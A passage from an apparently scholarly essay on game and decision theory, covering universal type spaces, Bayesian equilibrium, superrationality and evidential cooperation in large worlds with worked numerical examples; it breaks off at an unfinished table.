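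Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, nevertheless proved that a universal type space exists without these assumptions. They collected all the hierarchies that occur in at least one type space, rather than deciding in advance which hierarchies to allow. The collection is itself a type space, and every other type space maps into it in exactly one way. De Vito later identified the same hierarchies directly, by requiring a stronger version of coherence and common certainty of it among the players.

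### A belief that leaves a hole in the model

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, seem at first to contradict all this. They prove that a model of two players' beliefs always leaves something out. Their argument depends on the difference between believing and assuming. A player can believe many things, but its assumption is its strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. They then consider this sentence:

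Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob's assumption about her is right, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob's assumption about her is false, so she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann can't believe that Bob assumes this.

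An earlier result by Brandenburger shows the difficulty by counting. Suppose Ann has three possible states of mind, and Bob must be able to assume any non-empty set of them. There are seven such sets, so Bob needs at least seven states. Ann must be able to assume any non-empty set of Bob's states, so she needs at least 127, and Bob then needs far more. Allowing infinitely many states doesn't solve the problem, because a set always has more subsets than members.

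Brandenburger and Keisler show that the problem remains even if players only need to be able to assume what they can put into words, provided their language includes first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") applied to their own beliefs. In every model, some statement in one player's language is possibly true, but the other player can't assume it.

This doesn't refute the universal type space. Under the assumptions above, that space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities about the facts, but it may not have, for every sentence a logician can write about these hierarchies, a type whose strongest belief is that sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler list Mertens and Zamir's result among those that succeed by adding topological assumptions. They also construct complete models for a language without "not". In that language, players can't express "Ann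 believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", though they can express the denial of that statement.

The contradiction also disappears if players need only be able to believe each statement, rather than assume it, or if only one player must be able to assume everything about the other. Similarly, simulation causes no regress when only one player simulates. A player can therefore use types to describe beliefs about forests, music and payoffs at every order. But no model can cover everything that two players with the modeller's own tools might assume about each other.

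### From beliefs to choices

A type specifies what B believes but not what B will do. Harsanyi recognised that after replacing the original game with his lottery, he still needed a rule for solving the new game. His rule is now called Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is a plan that gives each type an act, or probabilities of different acts, so that no type would do better by changing its act while everyone else keeps to the plan.

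The stag hunt shows how types and plans work together. Hunting stag still yields 4 if the other hunter joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. Suppose that some hunters are ordinary, while others dislike venison and always hunt hare. The joint probabilities are the same as before, with "ordinary" in place of "keen", so an ordinary hunter thinks the other is ordinary with probability 0.8.

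If ordinary hunters plan to hunt stag, doing so is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to each of them, which is more than 3, so the plan is an equilibrium. If each type met its own kind only 70% of the time, hunting stag would be worth at most 2.8 and the plan would not be an equilibrium. Changing the probabilities of types can therefore change the prediction.

But it is also an equilibrium for ordinary hunters to hunt hare, because hunting stag is worth nothing unless the other hunter does too. The types and all their beliefs about each other's tastes are the same in both equilibria, so a hunter who knows the whole table still doesn't know which plan the other hunter is following.

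### Types with identical beliefs

Two types can also have identical belief hierarchies and still act differently. *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski, 2006) gives an example that works like the following game.

A referee tosses two coins and shows one to each player. Each player then presses left, presses right, or stays out. If the coins match, the players win by pressing the same button. If the coins differ, they win by pressing different buttons. Each player gets 1 for winning and 0 for staying out, and loses 10 for pressing a button without winning.

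A player thinks the coins are 50% likely to match whether she sees heads or tails. Each player knows the other thinks so too, and so on at every higher order. The heads type and the tails type therefore have the same hierarchy of beliefs about whether the coins match. Yet the players can win every time if each presses left on heads and right on tails.

Now suppose the referee keeps both coins hidden. The players' beliefs about whether the coins match haven't changed at any order. But if both press a button, they have only an even chance of winning, so pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 and both stay out. A summary that recorded only these beliefs would be the same in both situations, although the players win 1 each in one and nothing in the other.

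Game theorists call the heads and tails types "redundant" because they have the same belief hierarchy. Ely and Pęski object that the types aren't redundant, because the coins let the players match their actions to a fact that neither player knows. A player can't tell from one coin whether the two coins match, but both coins together determine whether they do.

Ely and Pęski repair the summary by recording what each player would believe if it learned the other's type. A player who has seen a coin would then become certain of the answer, with an even chance of either answer. A player who hasn't seen one would stay at 50%. They build a hierarchy from these conditional beliefs and prove that, with two players, it contains exactly what is needed to work out which acts are rationalizable for a type in any game. (An act is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other player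 that is itself consistent with both players reasoning this way.)

Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, argues that redundant types can change the equilibrium predictions only because the players are uncertain about something the modeller left out of the list of facts. In the example, the modeller listed only whether the coins match. If the list included how each coin landed, the heads type and the tails type would have different beliefs and neither would be redundant. Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proves that any model with redundant types splits into a unique model without them and a device that sends signals to the players. Like a single coin, each signal is uninformative on its own.

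Liu advises leaving out redundant types unless the modeller suspects that the list of facts is incomplete. This advice is easier to follow for a card game, where the modeller knows what the players can see, than for two planets. If similar histories have given the planets similar habits of thought, their choices might be correlated in ways that one can't infer from their beliefs about forests and music.

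### Why a type doesn't supply Δ

Even a type that includes such correlations isn't enough for cooperation in the donation game. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, A takes the plan for each of B's types as fixed. Let q be the probability that a keen B cooperates, and suppose that an indifferent B always defects, which is safe to assume because an indifferent planet that cooperated would give up 1 for a benefit of at most 0.5. A keen A then assigns probability 0.8q to B cooperating, whichever act it considers, so it defects for the same reason as a causal decision theorist. In the only equilibrium, every type defects.

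As with players matched by level, an observer who didn't know either planet's type could still find a correlation. If keen planets cooperated and indifferent ones defected, B would cooperate 80% of the time when A did and 20% of the time when A didn't, so Δ would be 0.6. But this correlation is useless to A because A already knows that it is keen.

One way out is to suppose that A isn't sure of its own type. Harsanyi's model rules this out. Heifetz and Samet also require each player to be certain of its own type, but they say that dropping the condition would change only a few lines of their paper. The universal type space would still exist, and an evidential reasoner might then learn about itself from its own choice. However, this wouldn't help a planet that knows it is keen.

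*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses types to study cooperation between causally disconnected civilisations. Treutlein points out that in any Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are independent given their types, so a player's act is no evidence about what others do. In a correlated equilibrium, players can receive related signals, so their acts can be correlated, but a player who considers departing from its signal still treats the others' acts as fixed.

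Treutlein therefore adds a joint distribution over the players' acts. For the keen A, this means replacing the single number q with two. Let q₁ be the probability that a keen B cooperates given that A does, and q₀ the probability that it cooperates given that A defects. The indifferent B still always defects, so

Δ = 0.8(q₁ − q₀).

If keen planets choose alike 90% of the time, q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.1, and Δ is 0.64. Cooperating is worth 1.16 and defecting 0.24, so an evidential theorist cooperates. In general, cooperating is worth more only when q₁ − q₀ is above about 0.42. The table of types gives the 0.8 but doesn't restrict q₁ − q₀, because two keen planets can have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about each other's payoffs whether they choose independently or always choose alike.

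The type could include the missing information, for example as a label for planets that reason the same way as A. A would then have a better idea of which counterparts might choose as it does. But as long as A looks for a best reply to a fixed plan, it will ignore any evidence its own act provides.

Other work on types is even less suited to this purpose. In a chapter of Veiel (2025), *Essays on Information Economics*, Olivier Gossner and Veiel look for the smallest summary of types that still lets players compute their best replies in a given game. In the donation game, the best reply is always to defect, so such a summary doesn't need to distinguish a close copy of A from a stranger, and it would discard the information on which Δ depends.

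### Whether types remove the regress

Harsanyi's model deals with one part of the problem. A no longer has to work through what B thinks A thinks, order by order, because four probabilities determine all the orders. The theorems about the universal type space also show that infinitely many orders of belief are not inherently inconsistent. The regress is therefore no reason to think that mutual prediction is impossible in principle.

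But A also has to know the table, know that B knows it, and so on. Suppose A suspects that B uses a different table, in which the types are unrelated and all four probabilities are 0.25. A can treat this as another difference between types, so that B may be keen or indifferent and may use either table. The extra types require a larger table, and A has to assume that B knows it. If A doubts this too, it has to enlarge the table again.

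The universal type space guarantees that this process has a limit, because it contains a type that represents whatever A believes at every order, but it doesn't give A a way to find that type. A would have to specify infinitely many orders of its own beliefs, most of which it has probably never considered. In *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, Kets (2014) observes that the standard framework models players as if they had infinite depth of reasoning, and extends type spaces to players with finite depth. A real agent could also use a small table and ignore its remaining doubts, although small differences at high orders can sometimes change what a player should do.

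Using a small table is reasonable when there is good evidence for it. An auction house that has sold thousands of paintings can estimate how much bidders tend to differ in what they will pay, and regular bidders can look up the same records. The forest-lovers have no records of other planets. They know they are keen themselves, but this gives them little basis for setting the probability that both planets are keen at 0.4 rather than 0.2, and even less for expecting the music-lovers to choose the same number.

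Even if both planets had the same table, they would still have to predict each other's choices. In the stag hunt, two different plans fit the same types, and each hunter's best choice depends on which plan the other is following. A shared table would therefore end the regress about tastes but not the regress about choices. Treutlein notes that such equilibrium concepts assume all players have the same beliefs about how each type acts. He considers this too restrictive unless something makes those beliefs agree, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. Planets that never meet can't interact repeatedly, and the types were supposed to replace mutual simulation.

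An equilibrium may not exist. With finitely many types and acts, Harsanyi's reduction to an ordinary game guarantees one. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* deals with games that have a continuous range of possible states, where this guarantee fails. Robert Simon found a counterexample in 2003, and Ziv Hellman another in 2012. The universal type space usually contains a continuum of types too, so proving that it includes both planets' types doesn't prove that the planets have an equilibrium to play.

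## Predicting from class membership: superrationality and cooperation in large worlds

Even if the two planets shared a table of types, the forest-lovers wouldn't know whether the music-lovers would choose as they do. Douglas Hofstadter argued in a June 1983 column (reprinted in Hofstadter 1985) that to settle this question, players need only know that they are all rational and all face the same problem.

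Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), presents a simplified version of the argument as a donation game for 20 people. Each gets the same letter and replies with C or D, without talking to the others. A reply of C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a reply of D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, D pays $5 more. But if everyone replies D, each gets $5, and if everyone replies C, each gets $38. Hofstadter's argument then goes like this:

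1. The letter has one rational answer, since C and D are unlikely to be exactly equally rational.
2. All the players are rational and have the same information, so they will all find that answer.
3. They will therefore all reply alike, and each will get either $38 or $5.
4. Since $38 is better, the rational answer is C.

Hofstadter denied that this requires any strange form of causation. He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children work out the answer rather than choose it, and everyone who does so correctly gets 39.

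A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Under causal decision theory, D is the only rational answer, so all 20 players choose it and each gets $5. The fourth step therefore assumes that causal decision theory is wrong.

Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because no authority will ever certify that distant strangers are rational. Two exact copies in exactly the same situation can't choose differently if they decide deterministically. They will still almost certainly choose alike if they differ slightly, such as when one has forgotten a childhood memory or reads the letter in a different font. The correlation weakens as the differences grow, but stays strong as long as they don't affect how the players reason about the problem. Oesterheld doesn't expect real people to be this similar, and says he wouldn't treat his own reply as conclusive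 evidence of how the other 19 will reply.

### The other prisoner as a replica

Lewis arrived at the same correlation from Newcomb's problem. He argued that any "potentially predictive process" could replace the predictor if its result would justify a forecast. The process can happen before, during or after the choice. His best example is a simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the player in a replica of the situation and sees what it does.

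In a prisoner's dilemma between similar players, the second prisoner is a replica of the first and takes the place of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Woodward (2006) rejects this conclusion in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Philosophers also dispute whether players who are only loosely similar are correlated at all.

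If Lewis is right, A can predict B with little computation. A and B are rough replicas of each other, so A can work out what it will do itself and expect B to do the same, without B's source code and without running any copies. The accuracy of this prediction is limited by how similar they are.

Leslie (1991) thought Lewis, who would still have taken the thousand, had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined having a double in the other half of the universe. If he wanted to kill a bird over there, he would only have to throw a stone in his own half, because his double would throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for making sure things get done.

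### A model with one number

Few counterparts are doubles, but a class that contains some near-doubles may be enough. Suppose that B is a random member of a class, and that a share λ of the class decides exactly as A does. The rest decide independently of A and cooperate with probability r. The probability that B cooperates is then

p₁ = λ + (1 − λ)r if A cooperates, and

p₀ = (1 − λ)r if A defects.

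Subtracting the second from the first gives Δ = λ. In the donation game, an evidential theorist should therefore cooperate when λ exceeds 1/3.

The value of r doesn't affect this decision. With λ = 0.4, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.2 whether half of the independent members cooperate (1.1 against 0.9), none do (0.2 against 0), or 95% do (1.91 against 1.71). If A isn't sure of λ, it can use an average, provided that its own choice isn't evidence about λ. For example, if A thinks that 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely, it should act as if λ were 0.4.

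More players can lower the threshold. In the game with 20 people, replying C costs A $5, but an average of 19λ other players reply C along with A, and each adds $2 to A's payoff. Replying C is better when 38λ exceeds 5, which means λ is above about 0.13.

### How a forecast can destroy the correlation

A can do worse by finding out something more specific about B than its class. Oesterheld gives an example in which a player in the 20-person game takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The postal worker there has read players' replies for years and now predicts them almost perfectly. He tells the player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and offers a pen to change the reply.

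With one other cooperator, replying C is worth $2 and replying D is worth $7. If the worker had said that everyone else would cooperate, the values would have been $38 and $43. In both cases the forecast is much better evidence about the others than the player's own reply is, so Δ is close to zero and an evidential theorist defects. The worker gives every player the same kind of forecast, most of them defect, and they all do worse than if they had heard nothing. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

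A full simulation of B has the same effect as the postal worker's forecast. Once A has seen the simulated B cooperate, A's choice is no longer evidence about B, and A does better by defecting. The program that simulates its counterpart and copies the result avoids defecting only because its author has committed it to copying. A description of B's class doesn't reveal what B does, so A's choice can still be evidence about B. This is the best argument for predicting from a class even when a more detailed prediction is possible.

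Oesterheld suggests that players could also protect themselves by committing to cooperate before they hear any forecast. An updateless decision theorist cooperates after hearing a forecast even without this commitment.

### Why a large universe helps

People on Earth usually know a lot about each other's habits and past behaviour, so a person's own choice adds little evidence about what others will do. Oesterheld therefore looks for counterparts much further away. He argues that the universe is probably so large, or one of so many, that there are vast numbers of agents we can never observe or affect. Some of them probably think about problems like this one as we do. The proposal is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, which lists work on the subject, ECL was previously called multiverse-wide superrationality and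 isn't currently one of the centre's research priorities.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, a civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has almost none left to reduce at home. It can either reduce suffering a little further, which is worth 1 to its own values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value those things. Far away, another civilisation cares about art and has made its own world about as interesting as it can, but that world still contains a lot of suffering, which it could relieve with little sacrifice. Both civilisations have to decide whether to make a small sacrifice to promote values they don't share. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

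Trade of this kind requires agents who reason alike but want different things. Oesterheld thinks this combination is plausible because a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's values. An evidential decision theorist can care about forests, music or anything else.

A player who tries to exploit the correlation with a rule that favours them can't expect to be the only one. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't care about Dennis's reasons for this rule, but they have similar reasons of their own. His choice is therefore evidence that others will also make exceptions for themselves, for example that Dana will decide that everyone should cooperate except Dana.

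### Why the distribution of values is enough

A civilisation that wants to cooperate in this way doesn't have to identify a particular partner. Oesterheld shows this with n civilisations whose decisions are perfectly correlated and whose goals are unrelated. Each can produce either a benefit of b_own for itself or b_other for each of k randomly chosen civilisations.

If all n choose to help others, any one of them has a k/n chance of being among those that a given civilisation helps. It can therefore expect

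n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is better when this exceeds b_own. The number of civilisations cancels out, and so does every fact about who helps whom. With three civilisations, for example, the forest-lovers can help a second planet that can do nothing for them, the second can help a third, and the third can help the forest-lovers.

The forest-lovers do need some idea of which values are common among agents who reason as they do. They can help those agents only if the agents care about what happens in the forest-lovers' part of the universe. Oesterheld thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution can give at least weak evidence about such values. If the forest-lovers are very unsure what some group wants, that group's values will have little effect on what the forest-lovers do.

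Perfect correlation isn't realistic, so Oesterheld also considers weak correlations with many agents. Perhaps 99.99% of agents never think about superrationality and aren't correlated with us. If a billion others remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. He distinguishes this from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because many more agents will almost certainly cooperate if their decisions are mostly independent of one another. Similarly, if each ball in a box of a million independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

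### One weighted sum for everyone

Cooperators have to decide how much to do for each other's values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, where a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. He starts from the modest requirement that if every cooperator likes one plan at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to Harsanyi then implies that the compromise maximises some weighted sum.

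The theorem would allow each planet to give its own values extra weight, but both planets can then miss out on gains. Suppose each planet counts its own values double. The forest-lovers could give up forest worth 1 to them and produce music worth 1.5 to the music-lovers, who have the same opportunity in reverse. Each planet counts its own loss as 2 and the other's gain as 1.5, so both refuse. With equal weights, both would accept, and each would gain 0.5.

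Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights are wasteful, but Treutlein later proved it for civilisations whose contributions add up. If they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with every weight positive, nobody can gain without someone else losing. If they use different weights, and each can trade off one value against another smoothly, they could change their plans so that everyone gains.

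A shared sum is also convenient for agents who can't communicate, because each planet can maximise its own part without knowing what any other planet is doing. The planets still have to arrive at the same weights independently, which is harder.

### Treutlein's model

In Treutlein's model, each player is a civilisation in a separate universe, and its type specifies its values and what it can do for each set of values. Two civilisations of the same type are interchangeable. The model also assumes that what a civilisation gets is the sum of what every civilisation produces for it. This assumption holds for the forest-lovers, who care about the total amount of forest, but not for someone who cares about average happiness across the universe.

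Let n be the number of civilisations and p(t′ | t) the probability that one of type t gives to any other being of type t′. Write u(t′→t) for the value that a civilisation of type t′ produces for one of type t. If each type follows a fixed plan, the expected utility of a civilisation of type t is

u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′→t),

where Σ means adding up over all the types t′. The first term is what the civilisation produces for itself, and the second is what it expects from all the others. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters.

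For an evidential theorist, Treutlein replaces p(t′ | t) with the probability that another civilisation has type t′ and takes a certain act, given that this one has type t and takes act a. The sum then runs over acts as well as types.

Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to say which beliefs about these acts are reasonable. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts in which any act a player might take is at least as good for that player as the alternatives, given what each act is evidence for.

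If both players of the donation game are certain to cooperate, the probability that B cooperates given that A defects is undefined, because it conditions on an event with probability zero. Spohn's definition handles this by using a sequence of distributions that approaches certainty. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − 1/m and both defect with probability 1/m. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 0 for every m above 1. As m grows, the distribution approaches certain cooperation, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, as are many other outcomes in larger games.

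### Two players or many

One of Treutlein's examples shows that perfect correlation isn't always enough. There are two types, and each player thinks that any other player is equally likely to be of either type. A player's act produces these amounts for players of each type, including itself:

| Act | For players of its own type | For players of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
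| Defect | 3 | 0 |

The most favourable case for cooperation is one in which everyone chooses alike. With two players, cooperating is then worth 2 from the player's own act and 2 from the other player's, for a total of 4. Defecting is worth 3 from the player's own act, plus 3 from the other player's if they share the same values, which happens half the time, for an expected total of 4.5. Both players therefore defect, even though each is certain that the other will choose as they do.

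With ten other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and defecting 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein describes this as a ten-player game, but the printed figures fit a game with eleven. With ten players, the values would be 20 and 16.5, and universal cooperation would still be a dependency equilibrium.

Whether a player gains by cooperating depends on the number of players. It loses 1 from its own cooperation and another 1 for each player with the same values who cooperates along with it, but it gains 2 for each one with different values. Half of the others share its values, so each other player who cooperates adds 0.5 on average. Two others exactly make up for the loss from the player's own act, and with three or more, the player gains by cooperating.

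### Doubt about how the others reason

Treutlein also considers players who aren't sure that the others reason as they do. Treutlein divides each type into those who use the same decision procedure as the player and those who decide independently. The independent deciders act the same whatever the player does, so they don't affect the comparison between cooperating and defecting. The weight on each type falls in proportion to the probability that its members decide independently. Doubting that music-lovers reason like forest-lovers therefore has the same effect as believing that there are fewer music-lovers.

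This amounts to giving each type its own λ. In Treutlein's example, let λ_same be the share of players with A's values who decide as A does, and λ_other the corresponding share of players with the other values. If A cooperates, it loses 1 for each correlated player who shares its values and gains 2 for each one who doesn't. When there are very many players, A's own act is negligible, and cooperation pays if

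2 × λ_other > λ_same.

With a billion other players and both shares at 1%, A loses about 5 million through players with its own values and gains 10 million through the rest. If λ_other is 0.4%, A still loses 5 million but gains only 4 million, so it should defect.

Oesterheld is therefore right that a large universe can make up for weak correlations, but only if they are weak for everyone. It doesn't help if A is correlated mainly with agents who already share its values. His estimate of 10 million extra cooperators doesn't distinguish between those who would help A by cooperating and those who would help A more by defecting.

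### When the other type seems rare

Trade also becomes less valuable as a civilisation grows more confident that the others share its values. Treutlein calculates the gain for two equally common types who choose the compromise with the largest product of gains, for two kinds of diminishing returns. In the first, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a value. In the second, it grows with their logarithm, and each civilisation has a billion units to spend. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over a world in which everyone pursues only their own values:

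| Probability that another civilisation has the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, halving the probability from 50% to 25% removes almost nine-tenths of the gain. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease", because A expects fewer partners and each of them does less for A, since they also think A's type is rare. With logarithmic returns the gain falls more slowly, because the first few units spent on a neglected value achieve so much that even a rare type is worth helping.

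These results make it risky for A to use itself as a sample of its class. Hofstadter asked whether the way out of conflicts such as the arms race lay in "recognition of our own typicality". A civilisation that considers its reasoning typical has a reason to think that others will choose as it does. But it may have a similar reason to consider its values typical, and if everyone had the same values there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld points out that a decision theory is compatible with any values, so agents can reason alike and still value different things. This doesn't establish how often they do, and the forest-lovers would need an estimate of that to tell whether a concert is worth holding.

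## Does the correlation survive when only a class is known?

If a share λ of B's class decides exactly as A does, A can work out whether to cooperate without knowing anything else about B. But A needs a reason to think λ is large enough, and whether a class label provides one depends on where the correlation comes from.

### Two sources of Δ

Δ can be high because B acts on a forecast of A or because A and B reason alike. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* isolates shared reasoning with a "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, B can observe no evidence about A's choice apart from B's own choice and its effects.

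Shared reasoning and prediction can both contribute to the correlation. Suppose B reasons exactly as A does with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3, B is a very different agent that predicts A correctly 90% of the time and cooperates if and only if it predicts that A will. With the remaining probability of 0.5, B's choice is independent of A's. Shared reasoning then adds 0.2 to Δ, and prediction adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24. Their sum, 0.44, is above the threshold of 1/3, though neither is alone.

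Now suppose B knows A only as "a civilisation that has studied decision theory". This label is the same whether A cooperates or defects, so B makes the same prediction in both cases. That removes the 0.24 but leaves the 0.2, which doesn't depend on B knowing anything about A. Δ is now too low to justify cooperating, so A should defect.

### How much a description can carry

B might have a description of A that is less rigid than a label, and somewhat more likely to be favourable if A cooperates. Let P(s | C) be the probability that B has description s if A cooperates, and P(s | D) the probability if A defects. Let g(s) be the probability that B cooperates when it has description s. If B's act depends on A's only through the description, then

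Δ = Σ g(s) × [P(s | C) − P(s | D)].

Since g(s) must lie between 0 and 1, Δ is highest when B cooperates on exactly those descriptions that are more probable if A cooperates. Therefore

Δ ≤ ½ Σ |P(s | C) − P(s | D)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how far the probabilities of the descriptions shift when A changes its act. For a fixed label it is zero. Here is a case where it isn't:

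| B's description of A | Probability if A cooperates | Probability if A defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unclear | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unreliable | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The shift is 0.3, so Δ can't exceed 0.3 however B uses the descriptions. With b = 3, Δ is always below the threshold for A to cooperate. With b = 4, the threshold falls to 1/4, and A should cooperate if B cooperates only with agents it considers reliable.

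The bound doesn't apply to counterparts who reason as A does, since their acts are linked to A's without any description. If a share λ of the class reasons as A does and the rest respond only to the description, Δ can be as high as λ + (1 − λ) × 0.3. Δ can therefore reach 1/3 with a λ of only about 5%, if the rest use the descriptions in the way that most favours cooperation.

B could also get around a fixed label by finding out how often agents with that label cooperate. Suppose A belongs to a large class in which 40% decide as A does, and half of the rest cooperate. Then 70% of the class cooperates if A does, and 30% if A doesn't. If B estimates this rate accurately and cooperates only with classes where most members cooperate, B will cooperate exactly when A does, even if B is nothing like A, so Δ is 1.

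This is consistent with the bound, because B's description of A now includes a rate that shifts with A's act. But the rate shifts only because others in A's class share A's reasoning. A must also not know the rate. If A already knew that 70% of its class cooperates, its own choice would give it no further evidence about what B had found.

### Which class?

Every agent belongs to many classes, and they can give different answers. Suppose the music-lovers have studied superrationality and are descended from solitary hunters. Half of the civilisations that have studied superrationality reason as the forest-lovers do, but only a fifth of those descended from solitary hunters do. If independent deciders cooperate half the time, the forest-lovers calculate as follows:

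| Class used for the music-lovers | λ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied superrationality | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Descended from solitary hunters | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The figures in the table don't determine λ for the class of civilisations that fit both descriptions, which seems the natural class to use. Suppose each class has 1,000 members and 100 civilisations belong to both. All of those 100 could reason as the forest-lovers do, or none of them might, and both figures would be the same. Adding more facts about the music-lovers shrinks the class until it contains only them. Then λ is either 0 or 1, and the forest-lovers don't know which. They need a probability for it, which is what they wanted the class to supply. Economists grouping players by level face the same choice of class when they decide whether level-1 and level-2 reasoners count as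 alike.

Oesterheld's partial answer is to look at the reasons for an act. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, we expect Bob to bandage his left arm when he hurts that one, not his right arm or Anna's, because we understand why she bandaged hers. Similarly, someone who cooperates because of the argument for superrationality learns nothing from that choice about people who reject the argument. Oesterheld says it would be fairly fruitless to try to cooperate this way with 19 people known to make fun of superrationality.

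On this view, the music-lovers' ancestry matters only if it affects whether they accept the argument. This favours the class based on what they have studied, but leaves open how finely to describe a reason. "Cooperate with agents who reason alike" and "cooperate with agents who reason alike when the cost is a concert" could apply to different groups. Oesterheld compares this to the difficulty of stating the principle behind an act in Kant's ethics, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. He suspects there is no simple rule, and that the right correlations would follow only from a full theory of how agents should decide and form beliefs about a world that contains them.

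### Knowing oneself too well

A may also know things about itself that make its choice uninformative, like the planet in Harsanyi's model that knows it is keen. Philosophers say such self-knowledge "screens off" the evidence. Suppose A and B have the same temperament, equally likely to be generous or selfish, because their species evolved in similar conditions. Generous planets cooperate 90% of the time and selfish ones 10%, and each planet makes its final decision independently.

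An observer who doesn't know A and B's temperament finds that B cooperates 82% of the time when A does and 18% of the time when A doesn't, so Δ is 0.64. For A, who knows its own temperament, Δ is zero.

Oesterheld uses screening off to defend evidential reasoners in cases like the smoking lesion, which causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. In his example, a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum. The gene presumably works by making people want gum, so someone who knows about the gene and decides by calculation may learn nothing more about it from their decision. Similarly, a wet lawn is no evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on.

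He thinks superrational correlations are different because they come from the decision procedure, not from a gene or temperament that affects it. A can know its temperament in advance, but it can't know the result of its reasoning until it has finished. If B is running the same reasoning, A still learns something new about B from its own result. This is why ignorance preserves the correlation, and why a reliable forecast of the other players' replies destroyed it in the postal worker example.

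I think this reply shows that some correlation can survive, but not how much. Suppose B decides by the same reasoning as A a quarter of the time and otherwise follows its temperament as before. The observer now finds a Δ of 0.73. For A, who knows its temperament, Δ is only 0.25, so it should defect. For someone who has watched many others play the same game, Δ may be even smaller.

An updateless agent could ignore what it has learned and follow the policy it would have committed to beforehand. Oesterheld illustrates this with a reliable predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. After tails, paying only loses money, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so the updateless agent pays. Similarly, a planet could choose the policy that looked best before it knew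 its own temperament. This helps only agents who accept updateless reasoning, and they still have to decide what they would have believed before they learned anything.

### Evidence worth having

Even if ignorance can be useful, an evidential agent doesn't always do best to avoid learning about its correlations. Finnveden shows this with a game that has the payoffs of the running example, where Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each can press a cheap button that reveals whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.1.

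Suppose both answers are equally likely. The average Δ is then 0.3, and paying without pressing the button is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 3 − 1) = −$0.10.

Pressing the button and paying only if the correlation turns out to be high is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = $0.25, minus the cost of the button. The information allows a trade that neither would otherwise have made.

The postal worker's forecast did the opposite because it depended on what the players chose. Finnveden proves that evidence leaves the expected correlation unchanged if it is equally probable whatever the agent chooses. The button moves Δ to 0.5 or 0.1, but the average is still 0.3.

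This also helps with a puzzle in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an FAQ on the subject: learning a lot about a partner seems good for ordinary acausal trade but bad for ECL. The FAQ suggests that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things. In Finnveden's terms, the forest-lovers can safely study how the music-lovers reason, but they can't safely find out what the music-lovers decided.

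The results are stranger when correlations run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a Δ of 0.5, but not the reverse. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so she gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average. Alice should therefore help the person whose choice is evidence about hers.

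She should also look for evidence about that person. Suppose each 0.5 reflects equal chances of a perfect correlation and no correlation, and she can pay $0.10 to find out which it is.

| Alice's policy | Average gain |
|---|---|
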